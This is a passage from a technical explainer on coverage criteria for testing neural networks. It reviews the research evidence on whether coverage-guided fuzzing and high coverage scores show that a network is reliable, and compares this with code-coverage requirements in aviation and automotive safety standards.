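Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on failures found with one coverage criterion and tested it on separate failures found with others. But the fuzzer made all of these failures from the same original images, using the same kinds of mutation. On CIFAR-100, it produced 923,289 failures from 7,400 seeds, or about 125 per seed. A network could therefore train on a foggy version of a photograph and then be tested on a slightly foggier version of the same photograph. The result shows that the networks learned to cope with these changes to these images, but not how they would cope with new images or with kinds of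 change that the fuzzer never made.

Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points on average, which suggests that retraining did little harm. But this isn't an independent check either, because the fuzzer's seeds came from those images and retraining used altered copies of many of them, with the correct labels.

The overlap may also affect the comparison between seed rules. With TensorFuzz's rule, retraining lowered accuracy on the original images by 21 points on average and by 43 points on CIFAR-100. Vekariya and colleagues plausibly attribute this to overfitting on a narrow set of seeds, but with FuzzInsight's rule the networks were also retrained on altered copies of far more of the final test images. Testing on photographs never used as seeds would show how much of the difference remains.

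Wang and colleagues warn against judging a retrained network by the failures it has trained on, since it may have memorised them. They recommend testing it on a separate set of difficult inputs, supplied by users or made with a different method. Searching the retrained network for failures again would also be a useful check.

In CLOVER's experiments, some failures also made better training data than others. CLOVER makes slightly altered copies of each failing input and averages the probability that the network gives to the same wrong class. In the paper's example, two failing inputs receive identical probabilities from the network. The copies of the first have probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, which average 0.57, and the copies of the second average 0.82. CLOVER ranks the second input higher because the network makes the same mistake more consistently around it. Choosing inputs this way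 improved robustness by 11–18% more than choosing at random from the same collection. RobOT's main rule for choosing inputs did about as well as random choice.

The number of failures a tool found was a poor guide to how useful they were for retraining. RobOT found fewer failures than ADAPT, but its inputs appeared somewhat more useful. CLOVER's improvement in robustness was 48–100% larger than RobOT's and 67–129% larger than ADAPT's.

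## How the coverage of a neural network is measured

A neural network runs nearly the same code for every input, so a few inputs are enough to reach maximum code coverage. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, and ten random test inputs executed 100% of the Python code in each. Coverage criteria for networks therefore use neuron outputs instead.

### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore in 2017, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of tests, a(n, x) the output of neuron n for input x, and t a chosen threshold. Then

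NC(T) = |{n in N : a(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

A neuron counts as covered if at least one test activates it. Both the text of the DeepXplore paper and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) define coverage this way, but the formula in the DeepXplore paper mistakenly requires every test to activate the neuron.

The ten random inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network, when each layer's outputs were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the threshold was 0.75. Neuron coverage could still increase, unlike code coverage, which was already at its maximum.

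The threshold has a large effect on neuron coverage. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the same 10,000 photographs through the classifier ResNet20 and measured a coverage of 99.16% at a threshold of 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75.

Which neurons are active depends on what an image shows. Pei and colleagues found that each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons in a digit classifier. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. But neuron coverage only records whether each neuron has ever been active, not which neurons were active together.

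### Dividing each neuron's range into sections

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data, from low(n) to high(n). They divided this range into k equal sections. The k-multisection coverage is the share of all sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = Σ (sections of neuron n that T reaches) / (k · |N|)

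The sum runs over all neurons. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range instead. If U is the number of neurons that some test drives above high(n), and L the number that some test drives below low(n), then

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 · |N|)

A related measure, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the upper side and equals U / |N|.

The score depends on k as much as neuron coverage depends on its threshold. On the small digit classifier LeNet-1, the standard 10,000 test images reached 64.5% of the sections with k = 1,000 and 37.3% with k = 10,000. Each input can reach only one section per neuron, so a test set with fewer than k inputs cannot score 100%. For larger photographs, Ma and colleagues used 5,000 images and k values up to 10,000. With k = 10,000, the highest possible score was therefore 50%, and the images scored 13.5% on one network and 22.8% on another.

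Coverage scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the criterion has the same name. For LeNet-1 and the standard test images, Ma and colleagues report a boundary coverage of 43.3%, while Usman and colleagues report 0.87%. The two groups probably used differently trained copies of the network and counted neurons differently.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has three neurons, each of which produced outputs between 0 and 1 on the training data. The tester runs three inputs, chooses a threshold of 0.5, and divides each neuron's range into k = 4 equal sections: 0–0.25, 0.25–0.5, 0.5–0.75 and 0.75–1.

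| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Neuron B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Neuron C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

Neurons A and B exceed 0.5 at least once and neuron C never does, so the neuron coverage is 2/3, or 67%. Input 3 alone would give this score. A threshold of 0.3 would raise the score to 100%, and a threshold of 1 would lower it to 33%.

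The k-multisection coverage is (3 + 1 + 2) / 12 = 50%. Three inputs could have reached at most nine of the 12 sections, or 75%. Neuron B's output of 1.2 is above its training range, so it is not in any section. It counts towards boundary coverage, which is 1/6, or 17%.

### How coarse the basic measure is

Twenty neurons that are each on or off have up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint patterns, although a real network may be unable to produce many of them. A single input that activates all twenty gives 100% neuron coverage but tests only one of these patterns.

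Full coverage is often easy to reach in practice too. Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few training inputs can be enough. DeepXplore reached 100% on all 15 networks in 7 to 196 seconds, starting from at most 35 seeds, though Pei and colleagues left out some layers that were hard to activate. Once the score stops rising, it can no longer guide a fuzzer, as happened with DeepHunter on ResNet-20.

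Counting combinations of neurons creates the opposite problem, because almost every new input can raise the count. Ma and colleagues also recorded which neuron responded most strongly in each layer and counted the different combinations. On the large classifier ResNet-50, 5,000 images produced 4,999 combinations, so the count mostly measured the number of images.

### Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers

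Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance requires for the most critical software. It applies to decisions that depend on several conditions, such as

((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

The tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For example, if b is 1 and c is 5, changing a from 3 to 4 changes the outcome from false to true. Four well-chosen tests are enough to show this for all three conditions.

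In the network version, a neuron i in one layer plays the role of the condition, and a neuron j in the next layer plays the role of the decision. A neuron's sign is negative if its weighted sum is below zero and positive otherwise. In sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover the pair (i, j) if

- neuron i changes sign between the two inputs,
- no other neuron in the same layer as i changes sign, and
- neuron j changes sign.

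The score is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. Three other versions replace one or both sign changes with a change in value that the tester considers large.

These conditions don't guarantee that neuron i caused the change in neuron j. In Sun and colleagues' example, neuron i's output falls from 0.4 to 0 and neuron j's sum falls from 0.8 to −14. Neuron i accounts for only 0.8 of this fall, and the other 14 comes from a neighbour whose output rises from 0 to 2 without changing sign. If that neighbour had stayed at 0, neuron j's sum would have been 0, which still counts as positive. The pair counts as covered even though neuron i alone could not have changed neuron j's sign.

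The number of pairs also grows quickly. Two 1,000-neuron layers form a million pairs, so Usman and colleagues compared groups of neurons instead. On ResNet20, the standard test images reached 24.66% sign-sign coverage and 99.63% coverage on the version that uses only changes in value.

### Surprise coverage and latent-space measures

Surprise coverage measures how unusual the network's activations are compared with those on the training data. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

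s(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ))

Here a(x) is the list of neuron outputs for input x, and μ is the average of these lists over training examples of the same class. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each output varies and how each pair of outputs varies together. With one neuron, s(x) is the distance between the neuron's output and its average, measured in standard deviations.

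The tester divides the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper limit into equal buckets, and the score is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. Suppose the limit is 10, there are five buckets, and four tests have surprise values of 1, 1.5, 7 and 14. The first two tests fall into the first bucket and the third falls into the fourth, so the score is 40%. The last test is above the limit and doesn't count. Two inputs can share a bucket even if they are unusual in different ways.

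Latent-space measures describe the inputs rather than the tested network. As Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, these measures use a separate network that learns to compress each input into a few numbers, called its latent representation. For images of digits, one number might reflect the slant and another the thickness of the lines. The tester divides the range of each number into k sections and checks which combinations of sections the tests reach. If there are d numbers and the tester considers them t at a time, the score is

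combinations reached / (C(d, t) · kᵗ)

where C(d, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the d numbers. With five numbers, four sections each and combinations of two, there are 10 × 16 = 160 combinations. Each input reaches ten of them, so full coverage takes at least 16 inputs.

A newer version, input distribution coverage, first removes inputs that don't resemble the training data, so invalid images can't raise the score. But since neither version uses the tested network, the same tests get the same score whether the network is reliable or not.

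### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that thresholds and sections discard too much information, and that criteria should not treat neurons as independent. They set eight requirements for a better criterion. It should describe neurons' continuous outputs precisely, capture correlations between neurons, and reflect both how a layer's outputs are distributed and how densely they cluster. It should also be able to use training data, run as matrix calculations on modern hardware, need little computation to update after each new test, and have no settings for the user to choose.

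Their own criterion, Neural Coverage, is the only one in their comparison that meets all eight. For a layer l with m neurons, they average the absolute values of all entries in the covariance matrix:

NLC(l) = (1/m²) · Σ |cov(i, j)|

The sum runs over every pair of neurons i and j, including each neuron paired with itself, in which case the covariance is the neuron's variance. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and for two tests one outputs 1 and 3 and the other outputs 2 and 6. Their variances are 1 and 4 and their covariance is 2, so the layer's score is (1 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.25.

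Yuan and colleagues first checked whether the score reflects how varied a test set is. They compared an ordinary test set with two artificial ones made by adding noise to just 100 of its images. One artificial set was the same size as the original, and the other was ten times as large. They argued that the original should score highest and the smaller artificial set lowest.

Neural Coverage always ranked the test sets in this order, while most other criteria scored the largest set highest. On ResNet50 with small photographs, the original tests raised Neural Coverage by 1.03 over the level reached with the training data, the large artificial set by 0.47, and the small one by 0.05. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.15, 4.54 and 2.52 percentage points for the same three sets, respectively.

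Neural Coverage was also higher for images from gradient attacks, and the networks misclassified nearly all of these images. Boundary coverage rose for them too, but also for altered images whose classification did not change. Yuan and colleagues concluded that boundary coverage responds to the alteration rather than to the misclassification.

When a fuzzer used Neural Coverage to choose which mutated images to save, 8,716 of the 10,000 saved images were misclassified, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random mutation and 1,063 of 1,817 for neuron coverage. This shows that the score helps select misclassified images. However, the fuzzer could try up to 50 mutations to find one that raised the score, whereas random mutation kept the first, so the result doesn't show how much the score helps for the same amount of computation.

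### The 2026 critique

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, accept that Neural Coverage can guide a fuzzer but argue that it isn't a proper coverage criterion. Two of them helped develop surprise coverage, a rival measure, but readers can check their main objections by hand.

The score can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 for two tests, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5.

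Because variance can fall as tests are added, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when a new test raises it. The result therefore depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and stays there when +5 and −5 follow. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25 and rises to only 62.5 after +10 and −10.

Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on small photographs, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on larger ones. Without shuffling, the score was the same every time.

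An effect of this size would not reverse most of Yuan and colleagues' results for classifiers, where the original test set often scored at least twice as high as the artificial ones. It matters more when test sets have similar scores. In one of their experiments with an image-generating network, the scores of two sets they expected to differ in variety were only about 5% apart.

The score also has no upper limit, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show what share of the testing is done. For the same small photographs, the original test set added 1.03 to the score on ResNet50 and 403.95 on another classifier, VGG16. The researchers advise developers to raise the score as far as they can. They suggest that exploration is nearly complete when the score stops rising, but it can also stop rising because the fuzzer is stuck.

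Averaging the covariance matrix also discards much of the information about correlations. Kim and colleagues compare these two matrices:

| Matrix 1 | | | Matrix 2 | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In the first case, the middle neuron varies with each of the other two. In the second, the outer neurons vary together and the middle one is independent. The absolute values add up to 16 in both, so the scores are equal.

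Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They admit that the determinant would not fix the other problems. It would also be zero whenever one neuron's output never varies or a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests.

Adding up the layers also distorts the score. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total because its outputs vary over a much wider range, so a large change in an earlier layer would barely affect the score. They recommend reporting each layer separately, although one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

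### The experiment with altered networks

Kim and colleagues also question the rankings that Yuan and colleagues used to judge their criterion. In one ranking, Yuan and colleagues placed the ordinary test set above a set of images with small adversarial changes that left the networks' predictions the same, because the altered images caused no new errors. Kim and colleagues argue that these images lie closer to the point at which the prediction would change, so they might reveal faults in a slightly different network.

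To check this, they used the tool DeepCrime to create 101 networks deliberately altered to imitate common developer mistakes. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them and the altered images detected 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced almost the same average distribution of activations as the full test set, and they took this as evidence that such copies can be just as varied. This experiment is less convincing, because a random sample usually resembles the whole on average even though it contains far fewer different images.

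### When a score can serve as a stopping rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that a coverage criterion should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should make clear when to stop testing. They found no other criterion that failed in the same way as Neural Coverage. TensorFuzz's count of sufficiently different activations has a similar problem, though, because it depends on the order of the tests. Suppose three inputs produce activations of 0, 1 and 2, and the minimum distance between recorded activations is 1.5. In that order, TensorFuzz records 0 and 2. If 1 comes first, it records only 1.

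| Measure | Never falls as tests are added | Independent of order | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, k-multisection, boundary and sign-sign coverage | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Surprise coverage and latent-space measures | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| TensorFuzz's count | Yes | No | None set |
| Neural Coverage, original formula | No | Yes | None |
| Neural Coverage, updated only when it rises | Yes | No | None |

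A coverage measure's upper limit is only useful if tests can get near it. Many neurons replace negative values with zero. If such a neuron outputs zero for any training example, no test can push its output below the range seen in training. A network made entirely of such neurons could never exceed 50% boundary coverage.

Neuron coverage has all three properties, yet one input can sometimes bring it to 100%. A stopping rule also needs goals for which the result of testing one input is evidence about the other inputs that meet the same goal. In the worked example, inputs 1 and 2 both fall into neuron B's top section, so input 2 adds nothing to that neuron's score. But the network could still classify input 1 correctly and input 2 wrongly.

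## Whether higher coverage means a more reliable network

Researchers have used coverage scores to support three claims. The first is that a fuzzer finds more failures if it keeps the inputs that raise coverage. The second is that a test suite with higher coverage reveals more faults. The third and strongest is that a network is reliable if its tests reach high coverage. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a criterion that helps a fuzzer find failures may still be useless as proof of reliability.

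### Coverage as a guide for the search

Running the same search with and without coverage is the clearest way to find out whether coverage helps. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Their fuzzer started from 1,000 texts and altered them by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. An altered text counted as a failure if it still resembled the original but the network classified it differently. Each version of the fuzzer produced 10,000 texts.

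| Coverage used as feedback | Failures among 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures, which could easily be chance. The three criteria together added 456, an increase of 29%.

Coverage may not explain all of this increase. The guided fuzzer added texts that raised coverage to its seeds and altered them again, whereas the unguided version seems to have altered only the original texts. A text that has been altered several times is more likely to get a different label, but its correct label is also more likely to have changed. The comparison would be fairer if the unguided fuzzer also added texts to its seeds, choosing at random from those that passed the test. Measuring coverage also takes time. The version with all three criteria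 needed about 265 seconds and the one with neuron coverage alone about 97, so an unguided fuzzer could probably have tried more texts in the same time.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, made a similar comparison for a network that locates people in crowded scenes. They collected altered images on which the network's precision had dropped sharply, then retrained the network on them. In some runs, they kept an altered image only if it also produced higher coverage than the original. Retraining improved precision on difficult images by 26–64% on average, depending on the type of difficulty, but requiring higher coverage brought no visible benefit.

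Coverage can even get in the way if the search has to maximise it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a coverage term to two gradient attacks, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that causes a wrong answer. In simplified form, the new search minimises

A(x) + λ · Σ D(l, x)

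Here A(x) is the attack's own objective, which falls as the attack gets closer to success. D(l, x) measures how unevenly the neurons in layer l respond, and λ sets the weight of D. Making the responses more even activates previously inactive neurons, which raises neuron coverage.

Without the coverage term, the attacks changed the network's answer on 65% of images on average. The success rate fell to 53% with λ = 1, 43% with λ = 1,000 and 35% with λ = 100,000. Some loss is expected when a search is optimized for a second goal. This is a good reason not to add coverage to a gradient attack, but it doesn't show that a fuzzer does worse if it merely keeps the inputs that raise coverage.

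Other studies compared gradient attacks with complete coverage-guided fuzzers. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that the gradient attack PGD uncovered failures more effectively than the fuzzer DeepHunter. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a larger network, a collection of satellite images and a second gradient attack. The gradient attacks again caused wrong answers significantly more often.

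However, the two methods found different weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on inputs from gradient attacks, the networks became less accurate on DeepHunter's inputs. Retraining still didn't help when DeepHunter could only change pixel values, for example by adding noise or adjusting the contrast. So DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur images, which the gradient attacks lack, doesn't fully explain the result.

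This is a good reason to use both methods, but weaker evidence that coverage is useful, because DeepHunter also differs from PGD in choosing its changes at random. A fuzzer using the same mutations without coverage guidance might have found the same weaknesses.

Coverage guidance probably helps most when failures are rare and there is no useful gradient to follow. In the TensorFuzz experiment, for example, guided search found many disagreements between 16-bit and 32-bit classifiers, while random search found none. The choice of coverage criterion often matters less than other parts of the fuzzer. In the FuzzInsight experiments, the rule for choosing seeds made a much larger difference.

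### Larger test suites and higher coverage

In early papers, researchers often judged a coverage criterion by adding adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause wrong answers) to an ordinary test set. If coverage rose, they took this as evidence that the criterion was sensitive to faults. But under most criteria, adding inputs of any kind can't lower coverage. It also can't lower the number of failures found. Larger test suites therefore tend to have both higher coverage and more failures, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

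Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, demonstrated the problem on ResNet-20, a network that classifies small photographs. A set of 5,000 test images reached 58.53% k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%. Without the ordinary images for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of a larger test set for an effect of adversarial images.

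Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size, using nine combinations of a network and a dataset that covered digits, photographs, driving and speech. For each combination and attack, they built 500 sets of 1,000 inputs, each set with a random share of adversarial inputs. They used a rank correlation to measure whether sets with a larger share had higher coverage. The correlation is 1 if coverage always rises with the share of adversarial inputs, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

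This gave 29 correlations per criterion. The table counts those of at least moderate strength.

| Criterion | 0.4 or higher | −0.4 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 | 2 |
| k-multisection coverage | 1 | 7 |
| Boundary coverage | 3 | 1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 5 | 1 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood version) | 13 | 0 |

For one steering network, sets containing more images with part of the view blocked had lower k-multisection coverage (correlation −0.99). A tester who chose the set with the highest coverage would have picked the one with the fewest blocked images.

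Surprise coverage did much better, with correlations above 0.9 on a digit classifier. But it depends heavily on the upper limit the tester sets for surprise values. When Chen and colleagues lowered this limit to leave out the most surprising 10% of inputs, the correlations for the digit classifier fell to between −0.23 and 0.08. On ResNet-20 they fell from at least 0.54 to −0.83 or below. The limit is meant to exclude irrelevant images, and no established rule exists for choosing it.

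Harel-Canada and colleagues also kept test suite size constant, with 100 images in each of their 2,095 suites. They correlated neuron coverage with the share of wrong answers for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Eight could not be calculated, and most of the others were weak.

The paper's correlations better support the modest conclusion that coverage and defects have no dependable relationship than the abstract's claim that higher coverage leads to fewer defects. On one digit classifier, coverage at a threshold of 0.2 correlated at 0.76 with the success of the Carlini-Wagner attack and at −0.16 with that of PGD. On ResNet56, a classifier of small photographs, most of the correlations were moderately positive for both attacks.

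The paper's evidence on unnatural images is more consistent. Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 comparisons, according to two automatic measures of image quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked whether the networks' answers were spread evenly over the possible classes. Coverage was negatively correlated with evenness in only 21 of 64 cases, and strongly positively correlated in three. They explain that the bias, where it occurs, arises because some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage pushes images towards those classes.

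### Adversarial inputs as stand-ins for faults

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the code that a developer can find and correct. Neural networks have no comparable set of faults to count, so most studies count adversarial inputs instead. These inputs are designed to make the network err, but they also differ from ordinary data in other ways, and those differences may affect measured coverage.

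The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack both alter images to cause wrong answers, but FGSM makes one large change while Carlini-Wagner keeps the change as small as possible. In Chen and colleagues' results for ResNet-20, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of FGSM images but only 0.14 with the share of Carlini-Wagner images. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to FGSM images being further from ordinary ones, which makes it easier for them to push neurons beyond their usual range.

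Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) had raised a more general objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found adversarial inputs throughout the many small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour, while ordinary inputs were comparatively sparse. If failures are nearly everywhere, reaching a new region doesn't indicate that a test is closer to finding one. Li and colleagues argued that earlier tools had found so many failures mainly because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because they achieved high coverage. They also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of ordinary inputs that the network got wrong.

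Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an error by the network from the effect of altering a text. They took 5,000 texts that a network classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that changed the network's answer and one that did not. In one example, the network had to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer.

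Adding the misclassified copies to the original texts raised coverage under nearly every criterion. On the language model Llama 2, boundary coverage rose from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on the attack. But the harmless copies raised coverage almost as much, on average about 0.3 percentage points less across all the networks and criteria. In models with both an encoder and a decoder, such as T5, the harmless copies raised boundary coverage more than the misclassified ones did, by 20.8 points compared with 19.9.

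Many of the small differences in favour of misclassified texts were statistically significant, so the criteria may respond to errors, but too weakly to be useful to a tester. Neural Coverage fell when Ren and colleagues added misclassified texts because its score can drop as a test set grows, a flaw that Kim and colleagues criticised.

### What coverage does measure

Coverage is better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. For classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of network and criterion.

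Coverage also depended on the number of classes. On the language model BERT, 2,500 texts from one class gave a boundary coverage of 39.9%. Adding 2,500 more from the same class raised it to 42.0%, while adding 2,500 from a different class raised it to 49.6%. The expected order held in 30 of 33 combinations.

A tester can use this to check whether a large collection of unlabelled inputs is repetitive. If the inputs have labels, the tester can count the classes instead. A varied set may still lack difficult cases. A thousand clear photographs of different animals may be more varied than a thousand photographs taken in fog, yet reveal fewer errors.

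Guo and colleagues counted 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing up to May 2025, and the results differ by criterion. In one of these studies, by Yan and colleagues in 2024, surprise coverage rose with the number of errors in a test set, while coverage based on individual neuron outputs did not. Neuron and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of classes, but surprise coverage hardly did. A criterion that tracks either errors or classes well may therefore track the other poorly.

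Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted violations of rules about how a network's output should respond to certain changes in the input, instead of using adversarial attacks. Some coverage criteria correlated with the number of violations, but the correlations varied with the size of the test set, the dataset and the rule.

A tester who can label only a few inputs may do better by choosing the ones for which the network's predictions are least certain. Two of the studies in the survey found this more effective than coverage for finding errors or choosing data for retraining. A third found that a version of surprise coverage was better than uncertainty at ranking misclassified ordinary inputs near the top.

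### High coverage and the network itself

A coverage score cannot establish that a network is reliable, because it doesn't measure whether the network's answers are correct. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs with 99% accuracy, and someone swaps the names of its two outputs. Its accuracy falls to 1%, but every neuron responds exactly as before, so the same tests produce the same coverage.

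Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks with higher coverage were more robust in practice, using 100 image classifiers. They measured robustness with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, and the CLEVER score, which estimates how large a change to the input is needed to alter the answer. According to a summary by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, networks with high coverage were not necessarily robust, nor were those with low coverage necessarily fragile.

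Yan and colleagues (2020) tested whether retraining on inputs that raise coverage improves a network. They used DeepHunter to find failing inputs that raised coverage and added them to the training data in stages. Coverage increased at each stage, but the quality of the retrained networks did not improve steadily. Yang and colleagues confirmed this and also retrained networks on failing inputs that left coverage unchanged. They compared the two groups on 11 measures of quality and found no statistically significant differences (the lowest p-value was 0.079). A modest advantage for one group remains possible, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer failures that raise coverage.

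Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, obtained a more favourable result by making coverage a goal of training. Their version of coverage is highest when a neuron uses all parts of its output range equally often. The table gives the accuracy under PGD attack of networks trained with and without this goal.

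| Training method | House numbers | Clothing | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| Ordinary training with coverage goal | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| Training on PGD images | 88% | 91% | 71% |
| Training on images from PGD with a coverage goal | 65% | 54% | 34% |

Adding the coverage goal to ordinary training roughly doubled accuracy under attack and barely changed accuracy without one. However, training on PGD images worked far better, and adding coverage to the PGD attack made that training less effective. Piat and colleagues conclude that coverage can serve as a mild form of regularisation, a constraint that helps a network generalise. This finding is about training, so it doesn't show that a finished network is robust if its tests reach high coverage.

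The results for other aspects of quality are no better. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fairness. When developers reduced a network's bias, its coverage sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

### Code coverage in ordinary software

Researchers already disagreed about code coverage when the idea was adapted to networks. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. They judged each suite by mutation testing, which creates many copies of a program, each with a small artificial fault, and counts how many faulty copies the suite detects. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative.

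A later paper that Holmes co-wrote, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), questions this way of controlling for size. Developers normally add tests because some code is still uncovered, rather than drawing a fixed number at random, so the larger size is partly a result of pursuing coverage. Comparing only suites of equal size can therefore hide some of the benefit. The objection applies to some extent to networks too, but the extra images in Chen and colleagues' first experiment were random, so they raised coverage without anyone looking for gaps.

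*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) reports a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covers and the number of bugs it finds, based on running ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. But the fuzzer with the highest coverage did not necessarily find the most bugs. Coverage was therefore a good sign of progress but an unreliable way to choose between fuzzers.

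The best defence of code coverage is that a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs, which is true regardless of these correlations. If a test suite covers 60% of a program, the developer knows the other 40% is untested and can look up which lines those are. High coverage is weaker evidence, because a line can work for one value and fail for another, as in the web-server function that failed only for 4,312.

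Part of this defence also applies to networks. Tests provide no evidence about a weight that is multiplied by zero in every test, just as they provide none about a line of code that never runs. Suppose a neuron outputs zero in every test, and its connection to a neuron in the next layer has a weight of 0.5. Replacing this weight with 500 would not change any test result, but if a later input made the first neuron output 0.1, the next neuron would receive 50 from it instead of 0.05.

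The argument only works if "uncovered" means that the neuron's output was exactly zero in every test. With a threshold of 0.75, an uncovered neuron may have been active at a lower level in every test. An unreached section of a neuron's range also doesn't correspond to an untested part of the network, because the same weights produce the outputs in all sections.

A gap in neuron coverage is also harder to act on than a gap in code coverage. A developer can read an unexecuted line, work out when it should run and write a test for it. A neuron that no test has activated usually has no known purpose. The tester can search for an input that activates it, but the search may produce an unnatural image, and nobody knows in advance whether any realistic input would activate it.

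### Coverage in safety standards

Aviation uses code coverage mainly to find gaps. DO-178C, the main guidance for software on board aircraft, expects developers to derive tests from the software's requirements. They then measure which parts of the code those tests have left out. The required thoroughness depends on how serious a failure would be:

| Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required |
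|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | MC/DC, decision and statement coverage |
| Hazardous (level B) | Decision and statement coverage |
| Major (level C) | Statement coverage |
| Minor (level D) | None |

Statement coverage means the tests have run every statement. Decision coverage also requires every decision to have evaluated to both true and false.

If some code remains uncovered, the developers have to explain why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may be unnecessary and need to be removed. Running extra inputs just to raise the percentage would defeat the purpose of this check. Even full MC/DC doesn't show that the requirements are right or that the software is free of faults. DO-178C combines it with reviews, analyses and tests of the requirements.

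ISO 26262, the international standard for road vehicles, similarly recommends statement, branch or MC/DC coverage for software units, with stricter forms for functions whose failure would be more dangerous.

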